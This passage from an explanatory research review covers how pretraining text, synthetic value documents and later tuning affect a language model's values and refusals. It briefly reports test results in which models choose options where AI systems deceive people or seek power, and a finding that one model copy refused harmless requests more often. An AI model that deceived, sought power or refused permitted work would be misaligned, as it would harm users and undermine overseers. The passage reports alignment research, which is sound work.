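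The tuning data also did little to oppose the behaviour in the test. Its safety examples dealt mostly with users who ask for toxic or dangerous content, while the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, a mismatch the researchers acknowledge. Tuning aimed at those risks might have brought the unfiltered model's 34% down much further. The result therefore applies best to values that tuning doesn't address, which probably include many opinions and may include the rankings of countries that Ryan and colleagues studied.

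### Early and late insertion

Tice and colleagues found that values can be added late in base training. They compared tuned models that had been trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining with others that had been trained on them only in the last 1% of base training. The first group chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%, although the second was trained on about a tenth as many of the documents.

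Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. A language model wrote each comment from a list of principles, in response to the preceding part of the document. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage, and a third was never trained on them. All three then had SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers followed the same principles.

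The team tested the tuned models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The team used each model's choices to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the model trained on the comments from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the other two, even though their SFT data also followed the principles. The early model also chose risky actions less often than the late one, by about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens) and by 19 points in the larger pair.

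The model trained on the comments only at the end resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the model trained on them from the start.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described AI systems in situations much like those in the test questions. A model may need only a short exposure to learn what an AI does in such situations, or when to refuse, but a longer one to change its priorities across unfamiliar dilemmas. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and inserted different texts.

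The benefits of early exposure also depended on the tuning data. When Minder and colleagues replaced the SFT answers with the original ones from the source datasets, which didn't follow the principles, the benefits shrank. They argue that tuning has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned during pretraining. They used no preference optimisation, so their results don't show whether the new priorities would survive it.

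### Differences that SFT hides

Two models can also behave alike after SFT and later behave differently. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material was harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. After the same SFT, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate.

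The team then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which made all the copies refuse less. The refusal rate of the copy trained on web pages fell by 32.2 percentage points, compared with 24.0 for the copy trained on safety material. The web copy's refusal rate also fell more when the team used GRPO to teach these two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It fell by 16.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the safety copy, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

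Text about how AI systems ought to behave gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety material did. DPO reduced refusals by an average of 21 points across three tests when the safety material came last, and by 36 points when ordinary web text followed it. The protection also shrank as the amount of earlier training grew. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens.

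Lu and colleagues measured refusals, not opinions, and the safety copy also refused more harmless requests. But if opinions behave the same way, a survey taken right after SFT could miss a pretraining difference that affects the finished assistant.

### Compassion after helpfulness and coding training

The type of tuning may also determine whether an added value lasts. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 8B model with extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with 5,000 examples of either general instructions or programming tasks. A judge model scored its answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. The answers scored 60.2% before SFT, 35.7% after SFT on general instructions and 65.2% after SFT on programming. The rise after programming was not statistically significant.

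Seawell and colleagues conclude that coding data preserves values much better than helpfulness data. This holds for SFT, but reinforcement learning lowered compassion scores with both kinds of data. On 114 questions in several languages, the model scored 15.4% after GRPO on general prompts and 30.3% after GRPO on programming. Its English and non-English results before tuning imply that it started at about 44%. The two GRPO runs used different reward models, so the type of prompt may not explain the whole difference.

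The added values may not be what faded. The team didn't test a Llama model without the compassion training, so some of the original 60.2% may have come from ordinary pretraining. SFT on general instructions also lowered the model's score on a broader English test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%, and its score on the animal test's control questions by 33 points. All of these scores could have dropped because the model learned to give less thorough answers.

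### Inserted values and absorbed values

Deliberately adding values through synthetic documents shows that pretraining text can influence a tuned model, but it is weak evidence of how much ordinary text does. The synthetic documents all favoured one side and often explained why, whereas a web corpus contains arguments on both sides of most issues, and these may partly cancel out.

Tice and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of ordinary text when they pretrained a model on data with most discussion of AI removed. Without any added documents, the base model's share of misaligned choices was 31%, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model, so ordinary writing about AI had apparently made the unfiltered model make misaligned choices more often. None of these studies ran a similar experiment on political opinions, in which researchers would pretrain two models on corpora with different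 shares of left-leaning and right-leaning text, tune them identically, and give both the same survey.

As far as we know, the split between Llama and Gemma arose without anyone inserting values, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one-word answers. A reward model that scores the word "freedom" highly won't necessarily give a higher score to an essay in favour of lower taxes or looser gun laws. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but most assistant replies are much longer.

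The experiments that changed the training text used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. The few results on size suggest that pretraining matters more in larger models. The gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size, and the benefit of early insertion grew when Minder and colleagues used a larger model and more text. Pretraining could still matter less in a larger model that goes through much more tuning.
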